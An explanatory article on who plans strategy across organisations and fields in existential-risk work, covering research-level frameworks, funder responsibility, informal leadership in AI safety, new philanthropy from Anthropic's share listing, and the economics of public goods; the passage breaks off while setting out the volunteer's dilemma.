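# Who Makes Strategy Across Organisations and Fields in Existential-Risk Work

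## What strategy across organisations and fields means

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Global catastrophic risk is a wider term that covers serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. People in artificial intelligence (AI) safety try to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. People in biosecurity work against pandemics, including deliberate ones. People in nuclear risk try to make nuclear war less likely or less deadly. A few small groups study neglected problems, such as how to feed the world if a nuclear war or an asteroid impact darkens the sky.

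Each organisation in these fields plans its own work. Strategy across organisations covers what they should do collectively, in what order, and how to divide people and money among them.

### Who works on existential risk

The idea of treating extinction-level hazards as a single class is much newer than the professions of arms control and public health. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, dates it to the early twenty-first century and cites a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A handful of institutes took up the subject. The body now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute started in 2000, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. CSER later organised the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk. *Working together to face humanity’s greatest threats*, by Currie and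 Ó hÉigeartaigh, introduced papers from the conference in the journal *Futures*. Much of the field's money and many of its recruits came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good.

AI safety grew slowly until about 2020 and quickly afterwards. Roughly 400 people worked in it full-time in 2022 and about 1,100 by September 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance or advocacy. These figures are rough because they miss many university researchers who work on safety without using the label, and probably include staff at broad institutes who spend most of their time on other things. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that the people who focus on safety inside the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

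Funding has lately grown faster than staff. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a small grantmaking platform, lists thirteen funders. Their entries total about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Many entries are best guesses, a few cover more than AI safety, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another.

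People working on biosecurity and nuclear risk are harder to count, since many of them work for governments, hospitals and universities and would not describe their job as existential-risk reduction. One donor's grants give a sense of how philanthropic funding is divided between fields. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 organisations that SFF recommended that year by subject, and finds that 86% of about $34 million went to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

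### Three levels

The first level is an organisation's own strategy. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it would use its new funding to expand in four areas, including its technical research team. The plan covers FAR.AI's own staff and projects, so its managers can carry it out on their own authority.

A field-level strategy is a view of what all the organisations in one field should do, in what order and in what proportion. *Four components of strategy research* (Aird, Shovelain and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from biosecurity, where somebody could fund doctorates, recruit senior researchers or introduce experts to policymakers. One organisation might run any of these projects, or a donor might pay for it, but considering them together raises new questions. The combination may achieve more than the three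 projects would separately, and the order matters because, for instance, doctoral students need someone senior to supervise them. The projects may well belong to three different organisations, none of which has to ask about the other two projects.

Cross-field strategy does the same for several fields or disciplines at once. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, in a 2019 article for the research group Convergence Analysis, give the plainest example, which is how to divide resources between existential risks given how large each one is and how soon it could occur. The risk that deserves the most money over fifty years may not be the one that deserves it first, so a single ranking of risks by importance would not be enough to decide how to divide the resources.

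### Convergence Analysis's scheme

The 2019 article also has the most developed vocabulary for this kind of thinking. Rozendal and colleagues sort research by how directly it bears on action. Values research, the least direct, is about what to value and yields a high-level goal, such as minimising existential risk. They define strategy research, which takes that goal as given, as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". It produces a plan with several strategic goals. Tactics research is about how to execute one of them. If the plan calls for less competition over human-level AI, a tactical question is how to foster trust between the American and Chinese governments on AI development. Implementation is the resulting action, which can include lobbying, hiring or commissioning more research.

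Two other kinds of research support work at all of these levels. Informing research finds out facts about the world, such as how big a risk is or when a technology might arrive. Improvement research makes the other kinds of research better, for example by bringing in a method from economics or the philosophy of science. "High-level" refers only to distance from action, so low-level work may be just as good and important.

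People who skip the strategic level still act on assumptions about what works, but leave them implicit. The article gives the example "when something seems important, try to persuade influential people of that". Acting on this assumption could do damage in a new field, where few such assumptions have been tested. Approaching the wrong officials, or approaching the right ones clumsily, might make governments less inclined to take the risk seriously.

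In the paper's model, how much strategy research a field needs depends on how far the field has come. Work at any level starts slowly, because the level above is still unsettled and nobody has yet sorted the questions. It speeds up as answers suggest new questions, then slows once the big questions have been answered or proved intractable. At that point, extra effort does more good one level down. The paper's rule of thumb is to work at the highest level that new information could still change substantially, and in 2019 it argued that for existential risk this was strategy. It did not recommend that everyone move to strategy, and it accepted that some tactical work and some action would be worth having at every stage.

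The article also argued for founding Convergence, so its claim about priorities deserves more caution than its definitions. A commenter named Max suspected that thinkers had already found nearly all the considerations that this style of research could reliably uncover, and said that Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable results within a few years. In a reply, the authors conceded that they had drawn the levels as a one-way sequence for clarity, and that in practice strategy needs a lot of feedback from the levels below.

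### Four components of strategy research

The 2020 article opens up the strategic level and divides it into four components.

The first step is to map the space. Researchers list the actions that anyone could take and their possible consequences, including ways an effort might backfire. The article suggests starting with what others already do in the field or in similar ones, then looking for options that lie between the known ones, go further than they do, or have nothing in common with them. The second step is to construct strategies by combining actions into packages and putting them in order, as with the three biosecurity projects. The third is to model causality by tracing how each package might lead to the outcomes that matter. The model can be verbal or numerical. The article cites one that estimates what a set of measures on alternative foods would achieve, made by ALLFED, a group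 that studies food supply in a global catastrophe. The last step is to prioritise by estimating the expected value of each package and choosing between them. According to the article, this choice matters a great deal because the best strategies are probably far better than the typical ones.

The authors expect people to move back and forth between components or to specialise in one. When a reader asked whether modelling was the hard part, one author, speaking for himself, agreed that it might be, but said mapping is harder than it looks because it is easy to map part of the space and mistake it for the whole. He also thought that some of EA's biggest successes came from mapping, such as noticing that AI safety was worth considering at all.

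Construction is the component that most clearly goes beyond a single organisation. Anyone can map options or model their effects from published sources, but putting the actions of twenty organisations in order requires knowing what those organisations plan to do, and the order has no effect unless they agree to follow it. Convergence Analysis wrote that "we (or the broader community we're part of)" would probably use several interventions at once. This wording barely distinguishes between choosing one's own next step and choosing somebody else's.

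### Strategy as the work of a group of people

In *The AI Safety community has four main work groups* (2022), Peter Slattery divided AI safety into four overlapping groups by the work they do, and compared each to a part of the United States government. The differences between the groups are clearest in the questions each would ask about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model.

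| Work group | Question about interpretability | Government counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | How should funders distribute money to improve it? | The executive branch |
| Governance | What is the best policy for it in a specific setting? | The Department of State |
| Technical | What would make machine learning easier to interpret? | The cybersecurity agency CISA |
| Movement building | What does the community need to do this work better? | The federal recruitment service |

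Slattery described himself as a non-expert and asked for feedback. One commenter, Jonathan Claybrough, saw no reason to separate strategy from governance, since people in governance already thought about the whole picture. Slattery replied that much strategic work, such as forecasting AI progress, belonged to neither governance nor technical research. Another commenter asked whether governance organisations should then defer to strategy organisations, as departments defer to a president. Slattery thought "deferring" was too strong a word, but he expected many organisations to welcome strategic insight, for example on who was planning what or where rival visions for reducing the risk differed.

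As that exchange shows, the analogy is limited because a president can instruct a department and cut its budget, while people who make strategy across a field lack that authority. Slattery named Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky as examples of the strategy group. Ord, a philosopher, could publish an argument and hope that others acted on it. Karnofsky had more influence because he was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and had a say in which organisations got grants, but he could not give those organisations orders. Slattery observed that most strategic work on AI was research, which he attributed to a lack of clarity and consensus about strategy. He classed funding as a kind of movement building that could overlap with another group, as it did with strategy in Karnofsky's case.

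The two accounts are compatible because Convergence classified questions, while Slattery classified people. A technical researcher who asks whether her subfield should have fewer staff is doing strategy research in Convergence's sense, whichever of Slattery's groups she belongs to.

### Forecasts, agendas, portfolios and safety policies

Several familiar kinds of document resemble strategy and often contain pieces of it.

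A forecast estimates what will happen, and when. Two people can agree that transformative AI will probably arrive by 2032 and still disagree about whether to spend the time until then on research or on legislation. Convergence's term for work like forecasting is "informing research". The term "strategy" is used loosely, though. Slattery listed the date of transformative AI among the strategy group's questions, and Rozendal and colleagues said in a footnote that they would also count informing research as strategy research if it was done for the sake of strategy.

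A research agenda lists questions for researchers to work on. It can be based on a strategy, but it usually covers only research and rarely specifies how many people should work on each question.

A grant portfolio, the set of grants that a funder has made, can look planned even when nobody decided how to divide the money. In SFF's main round of 2026, twelve part-time recommenders worked in three tracks, and the organisers had expected the Freedom Track to distribute $2–4 million. Manifund reports that it ended up with $31.22 million, more than any other track and about half of the $63.13 million recommended in the round. Similarly, the 86% of SFF's money that went to AI in 2025 may have resulted from many separate judgements about applicants rather than a decision about how much AI should get.

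A company's safety policy sets out which tests and safeguards the company will apply to its own models. Even a good policy is strategy for only one organisation, because it assigns no work to universities, governments or rival companies.

### Two hard cases

A funder's list of priorities is harder to classify. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, with a list of initiatives it wanted to fund. Jaan Tallinn's stated priorities for SFF include certification of data centres, liability laws and off-switches for AI. In a related case, Rozendal and colleagues at Convergence counted GiveWell's work of identifying its priority programmes as strategy research, and its evaluation of particular charities as tactics or as information for tactics. By that standard, a list of priorities counts as strategy if someone derived it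 from a goal by comparing alternatives.

A funder's list remains the funder's own strategy. It covers what the funder will support and leaves out work that the funder cannot or will not pay for, or that others already do well enough. Tallinn's list does not specify which measure should come first or how much effort each should receive. A field-level strategy would have to address those points for the field as a whole. A large funder's list can still shape a field more than any published plan, but that influence does not make it a field-level strategy.

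The other case is the detailed scenario, such as *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025. It describes how AI development might accelerate over a few years and how companies and governments might respond. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *Macrostrategy research* cites the group's scenario work as an example of macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale issues matter most for humanity's long-term future. FHI used the word for research into considerations that could overturn a high-level priority, and a vivid scenario might well overturn one for some readers.

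A scenario such as *AI 2027* is an input to strategy and belongs with informing research and the modelling of causes. A reader could accept every event in it as likely and still not know whether a biosecurity group should change its plans, or whether AI safety needs more engineers or more lobbyists. *AI 2027* would be a field-level plan if it also included a goal, steps towards it and reasons to expect those steps to work. It would be a better plan if it named who should take each step.

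That last requirement is the difficult one. None of these definitions assigns the work to anyone, and outside funding is often restricted to a single risk. Matthijs Maas, discussing donations to CSER, noted that some institutional funders support particular themes or risks rather than existential risk in general. AI safety alone has more than a thousand people, backed by over a billion dollars a year. That scale raises the questions of why planning for a whole field, or for several, is so often nobody's job, and who has tried to do it anyway.

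## Who is responsible: mandates, funders and informal leaders

Insiders who have looked for someone in charge of effective altruism or AI safety report that nobody is. They disagree about who should be responsible for the work such a leader would do, including strategy. Some think people are responsible only for what they have agreed to do. Others think money and influence give people duties, whether they want them or not.

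Most of this debate concerns EA and the part of AI safety that grew out of it. Little of it applies to a biosecurity official in a health ministry, whose superior sets her tasks.

### Four kinds of responsibility

In 2023 the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of EA's founders, tried to explain how the movement made decisions, after members complained online that they did not understand how this worked. He suspected that people were using different ideas of responsibility, and used the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond to distinguish these ideas.

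Someone has formal responsibility for a task if they have signed up to do it. The lifeguard at the pond has it, and so does a passer-by who wades in and tells everyone else that they are dealing with it. Interaction responsibility comes from getting involved at all, so a passer-by who starts to help has it without having promised anything. Negative responsibility is much broader and falls on anyone who could improve the outcome by acting. A bystander on the bank has it even if a lifeguard is on duty and other people are already in the water.

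MacAskill added blocking responsibility, which lies between the formal and interaction kinds. A rescuer has it if their attempt prevents other people from helping, or makes it much harder, and those people would otherwise have helped. A clumsy rescuer at a deserted pond doesn't have it, because nobody else was there to help. MacAskill thought that someone who blocks others takes on an obligation close to that of a person who signed up to help. He set aside the question of who pushed the child in, by accident or on purpose.

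If the insiders are right, nobody has formal responsibility for field-level strategy. Almost everyone in the field who could contribute has negative responsibility for it. In AI safety that is more than a thousand people, so none of them has much reason to act before the others do. People who publish plans or convene meetings have interaction responsibility.

Blocking responsibility is the hardest kind to establish. A researcher might decide against starting a strategy institute because she assumes that a large funder already does the same work privately. The funder would then have blocked her without doing anything, and might never find out. Showing that this has happened requires knowing what people would have done otherwise.

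MacAskill also speculated, without a survey to draw on, about why the disagreements persist. He thought people in EA tend to be scrupulous about promises, so they take formal responsibility seriously. They also see little moral difference between causing a harm and failing to prevent one, so they take negative responsibility seriously too. He suggested that this makes them less inclined to accept the common view that anyone who gets involved with a problem acquires a special duty to fix it.

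### Do-ocracy and the blamed volunteer

MacAskill called EA's way of working a do-ocracy, meaning that nobody assigns tasks and whoever takes one on decides how to do it. The main restriction is that people should consider how their projects affect others and avoid acting rashly on their own. He placed EA somewhere between a company and complete anarchy, roughly level with a loosely organised religious group or a social movement.

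People in such a system seldom act on orders. MacAskill distinguished three reasons why one person might do what another wants: authority, where the other person can impose a penalty, as an employer can; deference, where people trust someone's judgement without necessarily knowing the reasons for it; and persuasion, where the reasons themselves convince them. He thought EA was fairly decentralised in its use of authority and in the middle on the other two. Deference is important here because hundreds of people may choose their careers by what a well-known writer or large funder appears to believe, even if that writer or funder disclaims all authority.

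A do-ocracy, in which whoever takes on a task decides how to do it, works well for tasks that a few people can finish by themselves, such as running a conference. It works less well for strategy. Anyone may write a plan for a field, but writing one doesn't give them the authority to decide what other organisations do.

MacAskill conceded that many members did not see EA as a do-ocracy. Some were afraid to act alone even when they had no good reason to be. Others assumed that someone else was responsible for a problem or had already worked it out. He attributed part of the confusion to EA's rapid growth in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic limited in-person meetings and newcomers had to guess how the movement operated. Many naturally imagined something like a company, with more overall planning than actually took place, and anyone who believed a plan already existed had no reason to write one.

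The same misunderstanding can lead people to blame volunteers. Suppose a researcher starts a public list of AI safety projects and the gaps between them, and readers complain that it is out of date and leaves out whole subfields. They think she has taken on the job and is doing it badly, while she thinks the alternative was no list at all and that she never promised to maintain one. The complaints make her less willing to continue and discourage anyone who might have replaced her. MacAskill said he saw this pattern constantly, especially in work on running the community, and that people rarely pointed it out because they did not want to sound defensive.

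He had a stake in the argument because he was one of the people members blamed, and he worried that readers would think EA's leaders were disowning their responsibilities. That suspicion has some basis. "I never signed up for this" is a good answer from a volunteer who keeps a spreadsheet, but a weaker one from somebody whose decisions determine which projects can exist. MacAskill's own account of blocking responsibility helps to explain why.

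### Gooen's test

Ozzie Gooen, who runs a small research nonprofit called the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, argued that in most professions power comes with duties. A chief executive, for example, has a lot of authority and in return must look out for threats, take charge of strategy and make sure that important work gets done. Gooen thought Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had great power over EA but tried not to take on much responsibility for it.

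Gooen described what he would expect from a leader who was both responsible for these communities and accountable to them. The leader would communicate with them a lot, have a clear and publicly understood role, do a good deal of high-level strategy, and take significant action to make sure particular key projects happened. After a failure, they would acknowledge it and say what they planned to change. Gooen thought nobody in EA fitted this description and none of the funders would claim to.

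His examples went beyond strategy. One was that nobody had the job of vetting the FTX Future Fund, a large donor that later collapsed. Another was OpenAI's leadership dispute, when several people with ties to EA sat on the board. He asked whether anyone was responsible for how that went or for doing better next time. He also doubted that many people in positions of power spent much time on long-term strategy for EA. He thought many AI safety nonprofits were too small and scattered to act on the whole picture, particularly where the relevant information was private.

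#### Coefficient Giving

Gooen made clear that his view of Open Philanthropy was an outsider's impression. He believed that the team closest to EA organisations mainly saw its job as making good decisions on the applications it received, which is a much narrower task than a chief executive's. He also held funders partly responsible for the problem, arguing that EA consists of many small organisations in large part because its funders chose to support it in that form.

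Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, later said at a public discussion in July 2026 that the organisation might grow a lot, but "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). He saw a great deal of room for other organisations and approaches. Berger was predicting how much of the giving will pass through Coefficient Giving, but a funder's share of giving does not determine whether it accepts the duties on Gooen's list.

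Coefficient Giving has a mixed record against that list. It publishes its totals and many of its priorities, but Gooen complained that few outsiders understood how it made decisions. He imagined it giving two years' notice that it would close the team that funds EA organisations. He thought this unlikely but could not rule it out with much confidence, so he found it hard to recommend that anyone in the area make plans for three years or longer.

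Open Philanthropy has also done strategy research. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls joining full-time in 2019, when the organisation was setting up a team to examine the main beliefs behind its choice of causes. The team focused especially on transformative AI, and one colleague wrote a report estimating when it might arrive. Some of this work was public and other organisations could use it, but its purpose was to help one funder set its own priorities. Carlsmith does not describe any mandate to work out what the rest of the field should do.

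Gooen's description may already be out of date on making key projects happen. With Project Tailwind, its call for founders, the funder has gone beyond judging the applications it receives, which is closer to what he asked for. But the call is still an offer that nobody has to accept.

Gooen acknowledged that there had already been some improvement. Open Philanthropy seemed to be checking that its grantees met basic management standards, and both it and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had hired new people.

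#### CEA and the smaller funders

The name of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) suggests a headquarters. CEA runs EA's main conferences, its online forum and a community health team that deals with misconduct and conflict. When Gooen considered who was responsible for the wider duties on his list, he first answered that nobody was, then that CEA was "sort of" responsible for parts of them. But he thought it depended heavily on Open Philanthropy's money, had very little power of its own and had been through several changes of management. He noted that CEA had itself repeatedly stressed how limited its power was. Its long-running projects also left it with little capacity for strategy, although he had heard good reports of its new chief executive, Zach Robinson.

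MacAskill's description is consistent with this. In 2023 he wrote that one change a more centralised EA might make was for CEA to explicitly see itself as governing the community, which was evidently not how CEA worked then.

Gooen put EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in a similar position to Open Philanthropy, on a smaller scale. On strategy, SFF's 2026 round supports his view, because the Freedom Track far exceeded its expected budget. SFF may have good reasons to let its recommenders decide case by case, but nobody in the process seems to be responsible for how the money is divided overall.

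The comparison with a chief executive is imperfect because a board appoints and can dismiss a chief executive, and the staff have agreed to work for the company. If Coefficient Giving announced that it was in charge of AI safety, many of its grantees would object, but they would have no vote. Gooen asked for a leader accountable to the community as well as responsible for it, but a funder answers first to its donors. He expected the funders to decline most of these duties, and advised people in EA to plan accordingly and look for more sources of money.

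### What the Meta Coordination Forum can decide

People can also act on behalf of a field without being in charge of it by convening others who work in it. The Meta Coordination Forum is an invitation-only meeting for people who work on EA as a whole, for example on its recruitment, funding and institutions. Before the 2023 forum, its organisers sent invitees a survey and invited other community members to answer many of the same questions.

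Michel, one of the organisers, summarised the 36 replies from the wider community. They are useful as a record of what bothered people who cared enough to answer, but a poor guide to average opinion. The organisers had advertised the survey in a single forum post and thought the respondents were probably unrepresentative. They also often used language models to write the summaries.

Several respondents wanted the forum to discuss Open Philanthropy, whose influence they attributed to its near-monopoly on funding. They questioned its accountability and suggested finding other donors. Some raised the cross-field question of how EA should divide its resources between AI and everything else. When asked which obviously important things were not getting done, respondents repeatedly named coordination in AI safety. They complained that no particular group oversaw how people entered AI safety and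 governance, or tried to find and fill the gaps. The responses also included a request for strategy on behalf of the whole community.

Judging by their numerical answers, respondents seemed to want openness more than reorganisation. Their mean agreement was 5.1 that EA's leading thinkers and organisations should be more transparent, and 4.1 that EA should put more effort into building particular fields than into building itself. Many of their requests were for basic information, such as who made decisions inside EA organisations and what those organisations planned. Two people suggested electing some of the leadership.

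The organisers passed a summary of all this to the invitees shortly before the event. A reader asked under Michel's post about plans to act on the complaints, especially those about talent and the route into AI safety. The reply was that any plans would come from the individuals or organisations working in the area. So the forum could collect views and present them to influential people, who might then change what their own organisations did, but it had no staff or budget to carry out a common decision.

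The exchange resembles MacAskill's case of the volunteer who gets blamed. The organisers had offered to help with coordination by running a meeting and a survey. Someone who asked one of the first questions assumed they might also have taken on the problems the survey turned up.

### Informal leaders

People who have no official leader still want direction and find it elsewhere. In 2026 a writer on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the AI safety community discusses its ideas, argued that EA and AI safety had ended up with leaders nobody had chosen. According to the writer, well-known thinkers such as Peter Singer, MacAskill and Holden Karnofsky had once provided some moral and intellectual authority. By 2026 nobody had that standing, partly because of the FTX fraud, and the writer argued that less visible kinds of influence had filled the gap.

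The writer borrowed the argument from Jo Freeman's "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", an early-1970s essay about the American women's liberation movement. Many of the movement's groups had rejected formal leadership because they associated it with domination. Freeman replied that a group with no official structure soon develops an unofficial one, usually among friends who talk to each other outside meetings, and that people outside this circle cannot tell how the group makes decisions or how they might take part.

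Freeman's argument applies even if the informal leaders are able, well-meaning and not conspiring, because members who never granted them power have no means of taking it back. She also described how the press looks for spokespeople and creates "stars" when a movement has not appointed any. Other members resent the stars for speaking on their behalf, and the stars resent the criticism. Her remedies included giving specific tasks to specific people, making those people answer to the group that chose them, and rotating the jobs.

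#### Three centres of influence

The LessWrong writer identified three informal leaders in AI safety and accepted that all of them had earned much of their standing. One was Coefficient Giving, because it supplied more than half of the funding. The writer agreed that it had never asked to lead and probably should not, but its share of the funding gave it power anyway.

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, was another. According to the writer, its public statements shape what many people think about AI safety, the research it does or endorses becomes popular, and its staff's belief that powerful AI will arrive soon has spread widely. Working there brings prestige, and turning down a job there to work elsewhere brings even more.

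The last was the network around Constellation, a research centre that began as a group of friends sharing an office. The writer associated it with people from Anthropic, Open Philanthropy, Redwood Research (which does technical safety research) and METR (which measures the abilities of AI models). Many people had told the writer that this group seemed to decide which ideas were fashionable and who counted as legitimate, though Constellation has never claimed this role. The writer, who had spent much time both inside and outside the network, said the advantage of being inside came from having lunch with the right people or meeting them on the way to the lifts.

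This is one person's testimony, supported by conversations that nobody else can check. The claim about Constellation would be hard to test anyway, because a tight network of good researchers would have a lot of influence even if it excluded nobody. Some connections are public. Dustin Moskovitz, who set up Coefficient Giving with his wife Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic, and KSL reports that the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Carlsmith, who led Open Philanthropy's research on its basic beliefs about AI, left that year for a job at Anthropic helping to design Claude's character. These links show that people and money move between the centres, but not that the centres coordinate or that anyone is keeping outsiders away.

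The field's history supports the general argument better than the details about Constellation do. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace much of the vocabulary of AI safety to two small institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute. Their members wrote most of the influential early articles, and terms they promoted, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (roughly, an AI system's willingness to accept correction), are still in daily use. No one appointed these institutes to define the problem for the field. They were early, and Campos and Schiff also stress the sector's closeness to major donors. MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel, became the first investor in the AI company DeepMind after MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced him to DeepMind's founders.

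#### Checking the funding share

Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 is about 62% of the roughly $570 million in Manifund's digest of funders. Based on the expected figures for 2026, its share is at least 54%. SFF recommended about $29 million for AI organisations in 2025, or 5% of that year's total.

These percentages are rough because the numerator and denominator come from different documents. The digest's double counting and non-AI entries inflate the total, so Coefficient Giving's true share may be larger than calculated. Including the safety work that governments, AI companies and small donors pay for would make the share smaller. "More than half" is well supported for philanthropic funding of AI safety, but it shouldn't be extended to biosecurity or nuclear risk, where governments do much of the work.

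Coefficient Giving's share of philanthropic funding matters most to new organisations. A project it turns down may still find other funders, but they provide less than half of the money. Applicants therefore have good reason to guess what Coefficient Giving wants, even if it gives no instructions.

#### Who could grant a mandate

The LessWrong writer concluded that AI safety, and perhaps EA as a whole, needed formal leadership. More grantmakers would help spend a growing pool of money carefully, but they would not set an overall direction. The writer also feared that a movement without good formal leaders might eventually accept a bad leader.

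Someone would have to appoint these leaders, a difficulty that soon came up in replies to the essay. One reader suggested a clear mandate and short terms. A survey could sort people into about five groups by their views, and each group would send representatives to a kind of parliament. Another reader doubted that there was a single community to represent. Some people in AI safety want to pause or ban the development of advanced AI, and others want to understand and align it. A leader acceptable to both camps might have to avoid the strategic question they disagree on most.

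Freeman's remedies are easier to apply to a local group that knows who its members are than to AI safety, which has no membership list. The field's largest employers and funders answer to shareholders, boards and donors, so a vote by researchers would not bind them. A representative body could speak for the people who helped choose it, which might be useful, but it could not redirect a company's safety team or a foundation's budget.

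### Anthropic's listing and the new donors

The LessWrong writer expected informal influence to grow once Anthropic sold shares to the public, because so much new money would reach the movement. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) described the public stock offering as the biggest ever.

Canelakes (2026) sets out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* how Anthropic's wealth might reach charity. She draws on the company's filings, AP reporting and estimates by the news site TechCrunch. Every figure depends on the share price, which started at $83 in the offering.

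| Source of money | Estimated value | Who chooses the recipients | When large gifts could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic, which owns the fund | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledged shares | $23 billion at about $95 | The employees | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $53 billion at $95 | Follows the employees' gifts | After the gifts that it matches |
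| Seven co-founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 | The co-founders | Up to a year after the offering |

None of this money is a budget yet. The co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, but Canelakes points out that, according to the filing, their pledges are voluntary and revocable. Many employees will put shares into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a charity. The share price has also been unstable. According to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, it had fallen below the offering price by the following Tuesday.

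It is unknown how much money will go to existential-risk work. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes plans for the company's fund that include large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to specific groups of people, with the effects of AI on workers as the main example. The fund may not use its shares for lobbying or political giving. Employees may favour AI safety more. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions pointed towards organisations linked to EA and to AI safety research. Dagens PS reports that more than 60 current and former employees have pledged at least a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, which has roots in EA. That is few compared with a workforce of 5,300, although the pledge asks for a lasting commitment.

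If even 5% of the employees' pledges and the matching shares went to AI safety, that would come to about $3.8 billion at the prices in the table, roughly twice what Manifund's thirteen funders expected to give in 2026. Spread over ten years, the money would be a welcome addition to the field, but spending it in two would require many more organisations than now exist.

The new money could make funding less concentrated. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme, so more than two thousand people could become substantial donors, each free to disagree with Coefficient Giving. But they share an employer, and many share its view of AI. The fund would add to the company's influence, and outsiders will have little say in how Anthropic uses it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the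 co-founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and that the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote either. Anthropic has promised to disclose more about how it will govern the fund.

Much may depend on whom the new donors ask for advice. One candidate is Coefficient Giving, which KSL thinks is well placed to handle larger donations. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, about a third of what Anthropic's employees alone may have pledged. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who heads an animal welfare charity, told the same reporters that he had met a couple of Anthropic employees, but that the philanthropic advisers who help donors plan might matter more to him.

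Mint's *New AI millionaires want wealth advisers* describes banks and fund providers also competing for clients in their twenties and thirties, some of whom hope to give away a quarter of their wealth or more. Charitable consultants had so far seen only a handful of major gifts from AI founders. In *Charitable giving after Buffett* (Almazora, 2026), wealth planners from firms such as Northern Trust and BNY Wealth advise working out how much cash will be available before thinking about a legacy. Advisers like these are formally responsible to the client, who may never ask how a gift would fit with what other donors are funding.

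## Why single organisations have little reason to do it

A small organisation in existential-risk work that plans for the whole field does unpaid work for everyone else in it. Suppose a nonprofit with eight staff spends six months finding out what thirty other groups intend to do, and then publishes a plan for the field. The nonprofit pays all the salaries and delays its own projects, while funders, universities and rival nonprofits can use the plan for free.

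### Strategy as a public good

Economists call something a public good if its provider cannot stop anyone from using it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A plan on a public website meets both conditions.

The economist Mancur Olson explains in *collective action* (2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, why people who all want such a good may still not pay for it. Farmers who grow the same crop might all gain from a tariff on imports. Each would get the higher price whether or not he had paid dues to the organisation that lobbied for the tariff, and his dues would almost certainly not decide whether it passed. A member's share of the benefit from anything he does for the group also shrinks as the group grows, from a tenth in a group of ten identical members to a millionth in a group of a million.

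Small groups can do better. Each member keeps a larger share of what it produces, and members can see how their choices affect one another, so they have a reason to bargain. Olson's example is an industry with two large firms, where each firm gets half the benefit of any tax loophole it lobbies for.

Groups with one very large member can also do better, because a member will pay for the good alone if its own share of the benefit is greater than the cost. Suppose a plan costs $500,000 to produce and is worth $5 million to a field. An organisation that receives 2% of the benefit gains $100,000, so it leaves the work to others. A funder that receives half gains $2.5 million and should be willing to commission the plan by itself. Everyone else then uses it for free, which Olson called the "exploitation of the great by the small". But even the large member will usually pay for too little, because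 it stops when a further improvement to the plan would cost more than the member itself would gain, though the improvement might still be worth making for the field.

Large groups can also succeed if they use what Olson called selective incentives, rewarding members who contribute or penalising those who don't. Trade unions have made membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer their members journals, referrals and insurance. AI safety has no membership list and no dues, so the most likely rewards for writing a good plan are reputation, influence and perhaps a better job.

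Existential-risk organisations differ from Olson's farmers in two ways. They care about the outcome for its own sake, which should make them more willing to contribute. They also compete for grants and staff, and an organisation that writes an honest plan might have to recommend funding a competitor or closing one of its own programmes.

### The volunteer's dilemma

One good plan might be enough for a whole field, so the main question is whether anyone writes it. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) analysed a game in which a single contributor is enough. He linked it to what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each witness to an emergency leaves the others to act.

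In the game, N organisations decide at the same time, without talking to each other, whether to write a plan. Every organisation receives a benefit b if at least one of them writes a plan, and nothing if none does. Each organisation that writes one gives up c, which is smaller than b. An organisation therefore prefers to write a plan if no other organisation does, and prefers not to if another does.

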